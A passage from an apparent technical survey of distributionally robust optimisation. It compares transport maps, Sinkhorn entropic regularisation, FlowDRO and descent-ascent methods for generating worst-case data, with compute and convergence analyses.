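Drawing more samples from a discrete worst-case distribution only repeats its atoms. A map applied to the same n data points also gives only n outputs, so it must be applied to new values of x to produce new worst-case samples.

Xu and colleagues obtain new data points from a separate generative model, which turns random Gaussian noise into artificial data resembling the original sample. Their map then moves each artificial point to its worst-case position. To generate examples with a chosen label, they suggest starting from a different Gaussian distribution for each class.

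A proximal step could replace the map at the end of this process. The generative model would still supply the variety, and any unrealistic images it produced would be a problem for both methods. The choice between them again depends on how much computation each point takes.

### How many points justify training a map

Suppose a user wants worst-case counterparts for one million new points and each search takes 50 gradient steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, which together take about as much compute as two forward passes. The searches then take about as much compute as 100 million forward passes. A map that needs a single forward pass per point takes one million, assuming that a forward pass through its network takes the same compute as one through the classifier.

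Training the map also takes computation. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs for 2,000 iterations, with three updates per iteration and 500 points per update, for a total of three million point updates. Each point update takes about two units to find the gradient through the classifier and three to update the map, so training takes 15 million units. This brings the total for the map to 16 million units, about a sixth of the computation the searches take.

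More generally, let R be the cost of training the map, r the cost of applying it to one point and J the number of steps in a search. The map breaks even at

$$N=\frac{R}{2J-r}$$

new points. If r is at least 2J, it never does. With R = 15 million, r = 1 and J = 50, the break-even number is about 152,000.

Some maps take more than one forward pass. Xu and colleagues use a flow, which moves a point gradually by evaluating a network many times. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the flow has three blocks, each divided into three intervals, and the numerical method evaluates the network four times per interval, or 36 times per point. Each block trained for 15 epochs, so if they used all 50,000 training images, training made 2.25 million point updates and, at 12 evaluations per update, took about 86 million units of computation.

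Cheng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 map on 20,000 batches of 500 points, or ten million point updates. At five units per update, the same count as for Zhu and colleagues, training takes 50 million units. The table shows the break-even number of new points for the three training schedules.

| Gradient steps per search | Zhu and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
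| 8 | 1.0 million | 3.3 million | never |
| 15 | 520,000 | 1.7 million | never |
| 50 | 152,000 | 505,000 | 1.3 million |
| 100 | 75,000 | 251,000 | 521,000 |

These step counts are illustrative. Cheng and colleagues needed at most eight gradient evaluations per search, but on a small two-dimensional problem. Zhu and colleagues used either 15 gradient steps or up to 100 iterations of L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature to choose better steps. Each L-BFGS iteration can need several gradient evaluations. The training schedules come from experiments with different aims, none of which was to find the least training needed for an accurate map.

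The assumed network size matters too, especially for the flow. If each evaluation of its network took a twentieth of the compute of a classifier pass, 36 evaluations would take only 1.8 units. The flow would then use less total compute than searching beyond about 87,000 points for 50-step searches and 303,000 for 15-step searches.

How the user trained the classifier can also change the result. If robust training used a map as the adversary, that map already exists and needs no extra training. Otherwise, the user has to train one, and may have to retrain it whenever the classifier changes. A hospital that updates its model every month and checks 10,000 slides between updates would do better with searches than with a map in every case in the table.

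Zhu and colleagues' schedule can save substantial time on large jobs. If a classifier pass takes ten billion operations and the hardware performs 10¹⁴ per second, the million 50-step searches take 2.8 hours. The schedule would reduce this to 27 minutes, including training. With a classifier a thousand times smaller, the searches would take only ten seconds even without the schedule.

A map may be worthwhile below the break-even number if the user needs each answer quickly. A computer can run the searches for many points in parallel, but the steps of each search have to run in order. If a classifier pass takes 5 milliseconds, a 50-step search takes 500 milliseconds. With an equally fast network, a one-pass map takes 5 milliseconds and a 36-evaluation flow takes 180 milliseconds.

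These comparisons assume that the map's answer is as good as the search's, which a user can check by computing one gradient. Let g be the gradient of the proximal objective at the map's output. If γ is below 1/ρ, an inequality that Cheng and colleagues use implies that the output is within ‖g‖/(1/γ − ρ) of the true worst-case counterpart. For example, with ρ = 2, γ = 0.25 and a gradient of length 0.1, the error is at most 0.05. If that is too large, the user can continue the search from the map's output. Zhu and colleagues test this combination in experiments covered in a later section.

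## How does entropic regularisation turn the worst case into a density?

Entropic regularisation penalises the adversary for concentrating probability as well as for moving it. The penalty for putting probability mass on a single point is infinite, so the adversary spreads the mass at each data point over a density instead. Jie Wang, Rui Gao and Yao Xie brought the idea to DRO in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, first posted in 2021 and published in *Operations Research* in 2025. The entropy term is older and became popular because it speeds up the calculation of transport distances, using an algorithm named after the mathematician Sinkhorn. Wang, Gao and Xie use the term to replace the search for the worst v with an average over many v.

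### Transport cost plus entropy

The user first chooses a base measure ν, which determines what counts as spread out. The usual choice is Lebesgue measure, meaning ordinary length, area or volume. For a parameter ε > 0, the Sinkhorn discrepancy is

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\|v-x\|^2+\varepsilon\log\frac{d\pi(x,v)}{dP(x)\,d\nu(v)}\Big],$$

where π is again a plan for turning P into Q. The second term is a relative entropy. With a Lebesgue base measure it equals ε times the average log-density of the places to which the plan sends each x, so a narrow peak costs more than a wide one.

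The cheapest way to spread the mass at x is a normal distribution centred at x with variance ε/2 in every coordinate. The distribution closest to an empirical P is therefore an average of n such normals, which statisticians call a kernel density estimate. P itself is infinitely far away because it has atoms. Even the closest distribution has a cost, and if the cap is below that cost, the ball is empty. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the lowest usable cap is about 45. It is simpler to let Δ be the budget left after paying this minimum. The constraint then becomes

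$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}(Q_i,k_{x_i})\le\Delta,$$

where Qᵢ is the distribution of the mass sent from xᵢ and kₓ is the normal distribution around x. When Δ = 0, the adversary has no choice, and robust training reduces to ordinary training on data with added Gaussian noise.

### From a maximum to a log-average of exponentials

A multiplier λ separates the data points as before. For each x, the adversary now chooses a density q to maximise the expected loss minus λε KL(q, kₓ). For any q,

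$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(q,k_x)=\lambda\varepsilon\log\mathbb{E}_{v\sim k_x}e^{\ell(\theta,v)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}-\lambda\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(q,q_x^*),$$

$$\text{where}\quad q_x^*(v)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x\|^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Only the last term depends on q. It is never positive and is zero when q = q*ₓ, so q*ₓ is her best choice. The worst case is the average of the n densities q*ₓ, one for each data point, and the dual problem is

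$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\Delta+\frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb{E}_{v\sim k_{x_i}}e^{\ell(\theta,v)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\Big\}.$$

Wang, Gao and Xie prove that this equals the worst-case loss under very general conditions on the loss, the transport cost and the reference distribution.

The logarithm of an average of exponentials lies between the average and the maximum. If the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, it gives 0.51 when λε = 10, 0.62 when λε = 1 and 0.93 when λε = 0.1. As ε goes to zero with λ fixed, the formula becomes the unregularised dual, the maximum of ℓ(θ, v) − λ‖v − x‖², and the density concentrates on the v that solves the proximal step. As ε grows, the loss and the distance affect the density less, and it becomes closer to uniform with respect to the base measure. If the data can take any value, no uniform distribution exists and the density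 spreads out without limit.

Averaging avoids some earlier difficulties. For the loss 1 − cos v with γ = 2 and x = 0, gradient ascent could reach only one of the peaks at 1.90 and −1.90. The entropic density includes both, and the dual formula can be evaluated without finding either. For the loss max(0, v − 1) with distance as the transport cost, the Wasserstein problem had no worst case, but the entropic version has one for every ε > 0. Its dual objective rises without limit as λ falls towards 1, so the best λ is above 1. Each further unit of distance then adds λ to the transport penalty but only 1 to the loss, so the density decays and no mass escapes to infinity.

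### The three river readings with entropy

Take the readings −1, 0 and 2 again, with the loss v² and a Lebesgue base measure. The exponent in q*ₓ is quadratic in v, so each atom becomes a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean}=s\,x,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{s\,\varepsilon}{2},\qquad s=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}.$$

The mean is where the Wasserstein adversary would move x at the same λ. The budget Δ determines s through (5/3)(s − 1)² + (ε/2)(s − 1 − log s) = Δ. The table uses Δ = 0.25, the earlier budget for squared distance.

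| ε | Means | Variance of each | Average loss, Δ = 0 | Average loss, Δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39, 0, 2.77 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.21 |
| 0.1 | −1.38, 0, 2.77 | 0.07 | 1.72 | 3.27 |
| 1 | −1.37, 0, 2.73 | 0.68 | 2.17 | 3.79 |
| 10 | −1.26, 0, 2.51 | 6.28 | 6.67 | 8.91 |

With ε = 0.1, the worst-case density consists of three narrow humps with almost no probability between them, so it looks much more like the three atoms than like a normal population of river heights. With ε = 10, the humps merge, but most of the loss comes from noise that is there even when the adversary has no budget.

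### When the density changes the decision

For a linear loss θ·v, the worst-case loss is θ·x̄ + √Δ‖θ‖ for any ε. This is the formula for a W2 ball of radius √Δ, so atoms and densities lead to the same θ. For linear regression with squared error, Wang, Gao and Xie show that the entropy adds a second penalty on θ, the logarithm of a determinant.

Entropic regularisation changes the newsvendor's order, which stayed at 40 papers under a Wasserstein ball of any radius with distance as the transport cost. It replaces each past demand with a double-sided exponential density of scale ε. If ε = 5 and Δ = 0, he orders the 75th percentile of the smoothed demand, which is 42.4 papers. The adversary has no budget when Δ = 0, so the change is due entirely to smoothing.

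### Estimating the logarithm of an average

For most losses, the average inside the logarithm has no formula, so a program has to estimate it from random draws of v. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average. With the loss of 0 or 1 and λε = 1, the true value is 0.62, but one draw gives 0.50 on average, two give 0.56 and four give 0.59. Doubling the number of draws roughly halves the bias. The estimated gradient with respect to θ has a similar bias.

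Wang, Gao and Xie reduce the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo sampling. Each step picks a level k between 0 and L at random, with each level half as likely as the one before. The program draws 2ᵏ points, computes the estimate from all of them, subtracts the average of the estimates from the two halves, and divides by the probability of picking level k. At level 0 it subtracts nothing. The expected contributions from the levels, 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.03 and so on, sum to the expected estimate from 2ᴸ draws. With L = 8, the expected result is the same as with 256 draws, but a step uses only 4.5 draws on average.

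Suppose the loss is bounded, convex in θ, and limited in how fast it changes with θ. To come within a of the best objective at a fixed λ, the simple estimator needs on the order of 1/a³ samples and the multilevel one about 1/a², ignoring logarithmic factors. ERM also needs on the order of 1/a² samples, and none of these rates depends on n. The user can find λ with an outer search or fix it as a tuning parameter.

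Most neural networks do not have bounded convex losses. *A Stochastic Algorithm for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a convergence guarantee for losses that may be non-convex and unbounded. Wang (2025) objects in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* that methods based on the dual produce the worst-case distribution only indirectly. He proposes algorithms that find θ and sample from the worst case together, for uses such as stress tests.

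For worst-case inference, the density has an advantage over atoms because a user can draw as many fresh samples from q*ₓ as needed, and once λ and θ are known, the same formula applies to a new x. But every sample is a perturbed version of one known data point, so the samples don't include new kinds of cases.

### Orders, portfolios and image features

Wang, Gao and Xie compared two versions of their Sinkhorn DRO method, one using distance and the other squared distance, with ERM, Kullback–Leibler DRO and Wasserstein DRO. In their newsvendor problem, a unit costs 5 and sells for 7, and demand follows an exponential, a gamma or a two-peaked distribution. They drew samples of 10, 30 or 100 past demands, repeated each experiment 200 times, and measured how much of the gap between ERM and the true optimum each method closed. One of the two Sinkhorn versions did best in every setting. Kullback–Leibler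 DRO sometimes did worse than ERM.

The portfolio experiment used up to 400 observations and up to 100 assets, with the average of the worst 20% of losses as the main measure of risk. Sinkhorn DRO again had the best scores. In the image experiment, a pre-trained network converted each photograph in four collections into 512 features, and a linear classifier was trained on these features. As the test features were perturbed more strongly, the Sinkhorn classifiers' error rate rose more slowly than the others'. The table gives average computing times in seconds, with squared distance for both the Wasserstein and Sinkhorn methods.

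| Problem | ERM | Kullback–Leibler | Wasserstein | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor, exponential demand, n = 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 0.11 |
| Portfolio, n = 100, 100 assets | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 features | 10.6 | 12.1 | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| tinyImageNet features | 45.5 | 44.5 | 347 | 198 |

The newsvendor comparison puts Wasserstein DRO at a disadvantage. The loss is the larger of two straight-line functions of demand, so the squared-distance version has an exact convex program, of the same kind that Wang, Gao and Xie use for the portfolios. They instead call this version intractable for the newsvendor problem and solve it on a grid of 200 demand values. In the portfolio problem, Wasserstein DRO used the exact program and was eight times faster than Sinkhorn DRO. For the image features, the Wasserstein method was a gradient heuristic with no guarantee of finding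 the worst case.

The comparison also leaves out plain training on smoothed data, the case Δ = 0. When true demand has a smooth density, a kernel density estimate can give a better percentile than ten raw observations, even without an adversary. The experiments show that smoothing and robustness together beat the alternatives, but not how much each contributes.

### Detectors built from smooth densities

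Wang and Xie (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets*, apply the same discrepancy to robust hypothesis testing, where discreteness causes the most trouble. They put a Sinkhorn ball around each of the two samples. With a Lebesgue base measure, both worst-case distributions have positive density everywhere, so the best detector is defined for every new value.

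The detector they compute is still discrete. The exact problem has infinitely many unknowns, so they draw m random points around each data point and solve a convex program on the resulting 2mn points, where n is the size of each sample. For a new value, they average the detector's output at the five nearest of these points, giving closer ones more weight. They use the same nearest-neighbour rule to extend the Wasserstein detector in their comparisons. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the sampled program approaches the exact one as m grows.

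They tested the detector on Gaussian mixtures in 100 dimensions, with at most ten training samples per population, and on handwritten 1s and 2s, with five training images per digit. It had the lowest error in both tests. They also tried to detect when the distribution of a series of measurements changes. The table shows how often each method detected a real change when the false alarm rate was 5%.

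| Change | Neural network | Wasserstein | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between discrete distributions on ten values | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian to Gaussian mixture, 20 dimensions | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian mean and covariance, 2 dimensions | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian to Laplace, 1 dimension | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Each figure comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of up to 0.05. If the trials were independent, the gains over the Wasserstein detector are between 0.5 and 1.6 standard errors of the difference. None of these gains is convincing alone, although the differences are all in the same direction.

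*Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2024) uses a detector, parameterised by θ, that can be evaluated at every point without nearest neighbours. The worst-case densities follow from the optimal θ and multipliers.

### Decisions with side information

A newsvendor who knows the weather can use a rule that turns each forecast into an order. An adversary who can change both weather and demand may then create misleading links between them. Suppose the records contain two days at 10 degrees, one with a demand of 20 and one with 60. The adversary could choose the weather based on demand, making the day with a demand of 60 hot and leaving the other at 10 degrees.

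Zhang and Wang (2026) forbid this in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*. Their causal Sinkhorn discrepancy allows only plans in which the new side information depends on the recorded side information but not on the recorded outcome. The new temperatures for both 10-degree days must therefore come from the same distribution.

Let w be the recorded side information and y the recorded outcome, and let w′ and y′ be their perturbed versions. With squared distances and a fixed λ, define

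$$g=\frac{\ell(\theta;w',y')-\lambda\|w'-w\|^2-\lambda\|y'-y\|^2}{\lambda\varepsilon}.$$

The worst-case density has two stages:

$$q(w'\mid w)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\mid w}\log\!\int e^{g}\,dy'\Big),\qquad q(y'\mid w,y,w')\ \propto\ e^{g}.$$

The first stage averages over all outcomes y recorded with the same w, which prevents the new weather from depending on one day's sales. The ordinary Sinkhorn worst case has no such average. In an example with one feature and one product, the causal worst case is more concentrated than the ordinary one.

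The extra average puts another logarithm inside the exponential, which increases the computation needed for training. For a smooth, bounded loss that may be non-convex, Zhang and Wang's algorithm needs on the order of 1/a⁵ samples to reduce the gradient to size a, compared with 1/a⁴ for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

The experiments use a newsvendor problem with 5 or 10 features and 20 to 100 observations, and the decision rule is a smooth version of a random forest. Each method is scored by how much of the gap between ERM and perfect information it closes.

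| Outcomes recorded per feature value | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 42.3% | 36.2% |

Both versions had higher averages than the other DRO methods in nearly all settings. But when each feature value occurs only once, the causal condition has no effect and the method is ordinary Sinkhorn DRO, so the first row is a result for that older method. Detailed real-world features rarely repeat exactly, so in their market-data experiment Zhang and Wang group similar observations and treat them as having the same features. The strength of the causal condition then depends on the grouping.

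### Choosing the base measure and ε

The worst case has a density because the user chose a base measure ν that has one. If ν is instead the counting measure on a finite grid, the worst case is discrete. Wang, Gao and Xie recommend a measure that is easy to sample from and relative to which the true distribution has a density. If ν is Lebesgue measure on the whole line, the worst case gives negative demand a positive probability, however small. Restricting ν to positive numbers prevents this.

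For images, a suitable measure is harder to find. If digits vary in only about 13 directions, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, their true distribution lies close to a low-dimensional surface in 784-dimensional pixel space. A distribution exactly on such a surface has no density over pixel space, so a Sinkhorn ball with a Lebesgue base measure excludes it at every radius, whereas a large enough Wasserstein ball contains it.

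The user also has to choose ε. For estimating a density from n samples in d dimensions, the best kernel width shrinks like n^(−1/(d+4)), so it halves only when there is 32 times as much data in one dimension, or about 2 × 10³¹ times as much in 100. Wang, Gao and Xie point out that the best width for estimating a density may not be the best for making a decision, and they choose ε by cross-validation. With three values of ε and three of λ, as in their image experiments, the user trains nine models instead of three. Cross-validation on old data can't show which ε would suit a new hospital.

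### What happens in many dimensions

Xu and colleagues argue that Sinkhorn DRO suits low-dimensional problems because of its kernel form. Yao Xie helped develop both Sinkhorn DRO and their method, so the criticism does not come only from competitors. A short calculation supports their argument for the standard Gaussian kernel.

Let σ = √(ε/2) be the kernel's standard deviation in each coordinate, and suppose the loss is close to linear near x. The adversary then shifts the centre of the density by some distance m, and samples from the density lie about σ√d from the new centre. The number of kernel draws needed to estimate the average of the exponentials to a given relative accuracy grows roughly like e^((m/σ)²), which is 2.7 for m = σ, about 8,100 for m = 3σ and 7 × 10¹⁰ for m = 5σ.

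In 512 dimensions the noise is about 22.6σ long, more than seven times as long as a shift of 3σ, which already takes many draws. For the shift to be as long as the noise, the exponential factor would have to be e⁵¹², or about 10²²². Reducing ε shortens the noise but raises m/σ, so the difficulty of searching for a distant peak becomes a difficulty of sampling. An algorithm that samples from the worst-case density can avoid the exponential factor, but its samples have the same noise. For an image classifier, a typical sample would be a training image with a small adversarial change under a layer of independent pixel noise, which makes a poor stress test.

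Training θ is less sensitive to dimension, because noise matters only in directions that affect the loss. In the 100-asset experiment, the loss depends on the returns only through the portfolio's total return. The linear classifiers depend on the 512 features only through one score per class, or ten scores for CIFAR-10. These experiments show that Sinkhorn DRO can train simple models on data with many coordinates, but they don't test whether its worst-case density is realistic for such data.

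The settings for the image features suggest that much of the method's effect came from noise. Wang, Gao and Xie use half the squared distance as the transport cost, so their kernel has variance ε in each coordinate. For their values of ε, from 0.1 to 1, the noise in 512 dimensions is between 7 and 23 units long, while their strongest adversarial attacks moved the features by one unit.

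## How do transport maps represent a continuous worst case?

A transport map T sends each reference point x to a single destination T(x), without the random noise that a Sinkhorn density adds. The worst case is then the pushforward of the reference distribution P under T, meaning the distribution of T(x) when x follows P. The mathematical basis is a theorem that Yann Brenier published in 1991.

### Brenier's theorem

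The W2 distance is a minimum over transport plans, which, unlike maps, may split the mass at one point among several destinations. Brenier's theorem states that for any two distributions P and Q whose average squared length is finite, if P has a density, then exactly one plan from P to Q attains this minimum, and that plan is a map.

In one dimension, the optimal transport map T keeps points in order. It sends the lowest tenth of P to the lowest tenth of Q, and so on up to the highest. In higher dimensions, T is the gradient of a convex function, which gives a similar property: (T(x) − T(x′))·(x − x′) is never negative for any two points x and x′.

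The flood wall example shows why the density matters. With three river readings and a W2 radius of 0.5, the adversary had to split the mass at 2 metres, which no map can do. If we replace the readings with a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5/3, she no longer needs to split any mass. She raises every height between 1.24 and 3 metres to 3 metres, which uses up her budget and increases the probability of failure from 1% to 17%. This worst case has an atom at 3 metres, which the theorem allows because it requires only P to have a density.

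### From distributions to maps

For a fixed θ, compare the penalised objective for a distribution Q with the corresponding objective for a map T:

$$F(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,v)-\frac1{2\gamma}W_2(Q,P)^2,\qquad
G(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta,T(x))-\frac1{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

For any map T, let Q be the pushforward of P under T. The expected losses in F(Q) and G(T) are then equal. T gives one possible transport plan from P to Q, so its average squared move is at least W2(Q, P)². Therefore G(T) ≤ F(Q), and no map gives a higher value than the best distribution.

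For any distribution Q, Brenier's theorem provides a map T from P to Q whose average squared move is W2(Q, P)², so G(T) = F(Q). No distribution therefore achieves a higher value than the best map, and since the reverse also holds, the two maxima are equal. The same argument shows that the best map produces a worst-case distribution and that, among maps from P to a given worst-case distribution, the one with the smallest average squared move is a best map.

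Xu and colleagues prove this for any finite objective that depends on Q, not just an expected loss. For an expected loss, the two maxima are also equal when P is a finite sample, as long as every proximal step has a solution. For other objectives, the two can differ when P has no density. For example, increasing the variance of a single reading requires splitting its mass in two, which a map cannot do.

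Because G is an average over x, the best map solves the usual proximal step at each x. As noted earlier, each move then equals γ times the gradient of the loss at the destination:

$$T(x)=x+\gamma\,\nabla\ell(\theta,T(x)),$$

where the gradient is with respect to the data. Numerical analysts call this a backward Euler step. It usually takes a search to find T(x), because T(x) appears on both sides. The way back needs no search, because a worst-case point v came from x = v − γ∇ℓ(θ, v). For the river loss v² with γ ≈ 0.140, this is x = 0.72v, so v = 1.387x, as before.

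The map formulation therefore has the same worst case as the searches. Its practical advantage is that one network can learn the answers for all x. There are several ways to train this network.

### FlowDRO's sequence of flows

Xu and colleagues represent T by a differential equation. A neural network f with weights φ gives the velocity of a point at each position and time, and a numerical solver follows the point from time 0 to time 1:

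$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=f(x(t),t;\varphi),\qquad x(0)=x,\qquad T(x)=x(1).$$

Two points that start apart never meet on such a path, so the map is invertible. It can move many river heights close to 3 metres but cannot move them all to exactly 3. Continuous normalising flows, generative models that turn data into Gaussian noise, use the same kind of equation and often the same penalty on movement. FlowDRO replaces their Gaussian target with the loss of the model under attack.

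With θ fixed, the method trains a sequence of K small flows, or blocks:

1. Train one block to maximise G on the data points.
2. Freeze that block and pass all the data points through it.
3. Train a new block to maximise G, treating the moved points as the reference.
4. Repeat until there are K blocks, and let T be all the blocks applied in order.

Training one small block at a time takes less memory than training one large network, which allows larger batches and a more accurate solver. The user can also stop adding blocks once the attack is strong enough.

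Each block is penalised only for movement from the previous block's output, so the complete map doesn't generally maximise the original objective. Suppose the loss is v₁² + ½v₂² and three blocks are each solved exactly with γ = 0.2. Each block multiplies v₁ by 1/(1 − 0.4) and v₂ by 1/(1 − 0.2), so the three together multiply them by 4.63 and 1.95. A true worst case that multiplies v₁ by 4.63 has γ = 0.39 and multiplies v₂ by only 1.64, so no single γ gives both of the blocks' factors.

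The three values of γ also add up to 0.6, at which the single-step problem has no finite maximum because the loss v₁² grows faster than the penalty. With more and smaller blocks, the method approaches continuous gradient ascent on the loss, and how far the data move depends on when the user stops. A sequence of blocks can therefore produce large perturbations, but the user can't read off their Wasserstein radius from the values of γ.

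Xu and colleagues describe a simpler loop, with a single γ, for training a robust model. It updates the flow several times, takes one gradient step in θ on the moved data, and repeats. They derive conditions that a worst-case distribution with a density must satisfy, but prove no convergence rate for either procedure.

### Proximal updates in Wasserstein space

In 1998, Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto showed how to follow the spread of a diffusing substance through a series of optimisation problems. Each problem includes a penalty on the W2 distance from the previous distribution, which keeps the steps short. Zhu and colleagues apply these Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto (JKO) steps to the adversary. At iteration k, with a step size s, she solves

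$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta_k,v)-\frac1{2\gamma}W_2(Q,P)^2-\frac1{2s}W_2(Q,Q_k)^2\Big\}.$$

The γ penalty measures distance from the reference distribution and applies throughout, while the s penalty measures distance from the previous distribution and vanishes when the distribution stops changing. FlowDRO's later blocks keep only a penalty on distance from the previous distribution, which is why they can drift away from the original problem.

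For the river loss v², with γ ≈ 0.140 and s = 1, the readings after one, two and three exact steps are 1.324, 1.377 and 1.386 times their original values. With further steps, this factor settles at its worst-case value of 1.387.

In practice, a neural network represents the new map T, and the program trains it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta_k,T(x))-\frac1{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2-\frac1{2s}\|T(x)-T_k(x)\|^2\Big].$$

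In more than one dimension, this step isn't always the same as the JKO step, because a single map may not be the optimal transport map from both P and Q_k. For a fixed θ, repeated steps of either kind converge to the same worst case when γ < 1/ρ, where ρ again bounds the upward curvature of the loss in v.

The alternating algorithm starts with a map that leaves every point where it is, then repeats two updates:

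1. Starting from the previous weights, train the network on the objective above for a few steps to obtain T_{k+1}.
2. Take one gradient step in θ, using the points T_{k+1}(x) as data.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse a double loop, which takes enough proximal steps to get close to the worst case before each update of θ. They add the penalty on sudden changes because training a map without it can be unstable or can send nearly all the points to a few of the high-loss places.

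### Moving particles and teaching a network to follow

Cheng and colleagues keep the adversary and the network separate. Their program stores a particle vᵢ for every data point xᵢ, starting at vᵢ = xᵢ. For each batch B of m points, it updates the particles and the model together:

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\eta\Big(\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v_i)-\frac{v_i-x_i}{\gamma}\Big)\ \text{ for } i\in B,\qquad
\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,v_i).$$

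In this gradient descent–ascent scheme, each particle takes an ascent step of size η on the proximal objective, and the model takes a descent step of size τ on its average loss. Both updates use the old values of θ and vᵢ.

Suppose the readings are −1, 0 and 2, the loss is (v − θ)² and γ is 0.25. The particles start at the readings, θ starts at 0 and both step sizes are 0.1. The first update moves the particles to −1.2, 0 and 2.4 and θ to 0.07. After 30 updates on the full sample, θ and all three particles are within 0.01 of the solution, which has θ = 0.33 and particles at −2.33, −0.33 and 3.67.

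The double-loop method runs a full search before each update of θ. Here, each particle takes one step per visit and keeps its position until the next visit. The method must therefore store a moved copy of the dataset, which is about 154 million numbers for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at full resolution.

A separate network T_φ learns to reproduce the moves by minimising the matching loss

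$$\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\|T_\varphi(x_i)-v_i\|^2 .$$

Training the network is ordinary regression, with the original points as inputs and the particles as targets. It can start before the particles have converged, and the network's updates need no gradient through the classifier.

The classifier's training data determines whether errors in the transport map affect it. FlowDRO and the neural version of the alternating algorithm train the classifier θ on the network's outputs, so a poor map is also a weak adversary. The method of Cheng and colleagues trains θ on the particles, so a poor network doesn't harm the classifier, but it still gives wrong worst-case counterparts for new data.

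### Convergence when the adversary has no false peaks

Guarantees for these methods concern ε-stationary points, where the gradients are at most of order ε. The size of the gradient with respect to T is the root-mean-square length of ∇ℓ(θ, T(x)) − (T(x) − x)/γ when x follows P. At an exactly stationary point, small changes to the model's θ or the adversary's T leave the objective unchanged to first order.

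The main theorem of Cheng and colleagues assumes that the gradient of the loss changes by at most l₀ per unit of change in θ and v together. The worst-case value must also have a finite lower bound over θ. Their remaining assumption concerns the proximal objective h(v) = ℓ(θ, v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ). It must have a unique maximiser, with maximum value h*, and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for some μ > 0:

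$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h(v)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(h^*-h(v)\big)\quad\text{for every } v.$$

For example, if μ is 2 and the slope at v is 0.2, then h(v) is within 0.01 of the maximum. The condition rules out flat points below the maximum, including lower peaks, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at one. The same μ has to work for every θ and almost every x.

A strongly concave objective always satisfies the condition, and so do some objectives that aren't concave. For example, the loss 1.5 cos 2v has ρ = 6, which gives a safe limit of 1/6 for γ. At γ = 0.5, three times that limit, the condition still holds if all the reference points lie between −0.7 and 0.7, because each search has only one stationary point. It fails if there is a reference point at x = 1, because the search from there also has a lower peak near v = 2.46.

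If P has a positive density everywhere, as a normal distribution does, this theorem can't apply when γ exceeds 1/ρ, although Cheng and colleagues present their theory as covering both small and large γ. To see why, take any v and let x = v − γ∇ℓ(θ, v). The objective of the search from x has zero slope at v, so under the condition v must be its global maximum. The function ½‖v‖² − γℓ(θ, v) therefore lies on or above its tangent plane at every v, so it is convex, which requires γρ ≤ 1. The cosine example avoids this limit only because the starting points that violate the condition have probability zero.

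When the assumptions hold, descent–ascent reaches an ε-stationary point within a number of updates of order

$$\frac{\kappa^2 l}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad l=l_0+\frac1\gamma,\qquad \kappa=\frac l\mu .$$

Halving ε therefore takes up to four times as many updates. The theorem uses step sizes of order 1/l for the map and 1/(κ²l) for θ, so that the map can adjust to changes in θ. The factor κ²l can be large. For the loss (v − θ)², l₀ is 4 and μ is 1/γ − 2. Raising γ from 0.25 to 0.45, close to the limit of 0.5, increases κ²l from 128 to about 4,900.

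The smoothness assumption is also hard to satisfy with deep networks. The gradient with respect to one layer's weights scales with the weights of the later layers, so there may be no finite l₀ if the weights are unbounded.

### Letting the model react faster

Cheng and colleagues prove two more results that don't use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. In both, θ takes the larger steps and the adversary moves slowly. The analysis then concerns a different problem, in which the adversary chooses a map first and the model responds:

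$$\max_T\ \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\ell(\theta,T(x))-\frac1{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big].$$

Plain descent–ascent again takes on the order of ε⁻² updates, assuming that the average loss over the moved data is strongly convex in θ. The loss at some data points may still curve downwards in θ, as long as upward curvature at other points outweighs it.

The other result replaces the adversary's gradient step with a proximal update of T, with step size s < 1/ρ. The average loss can now curve downwards in θ if its value depends strongly enough on θ and v in combination. For single numbers, let a, b and c be the second derivatives of the loss in θ, in θ and v jointly, and in v. The condition is that the average of

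$$a+\frac{b^2}{1/s+1/\gamma-c}$$

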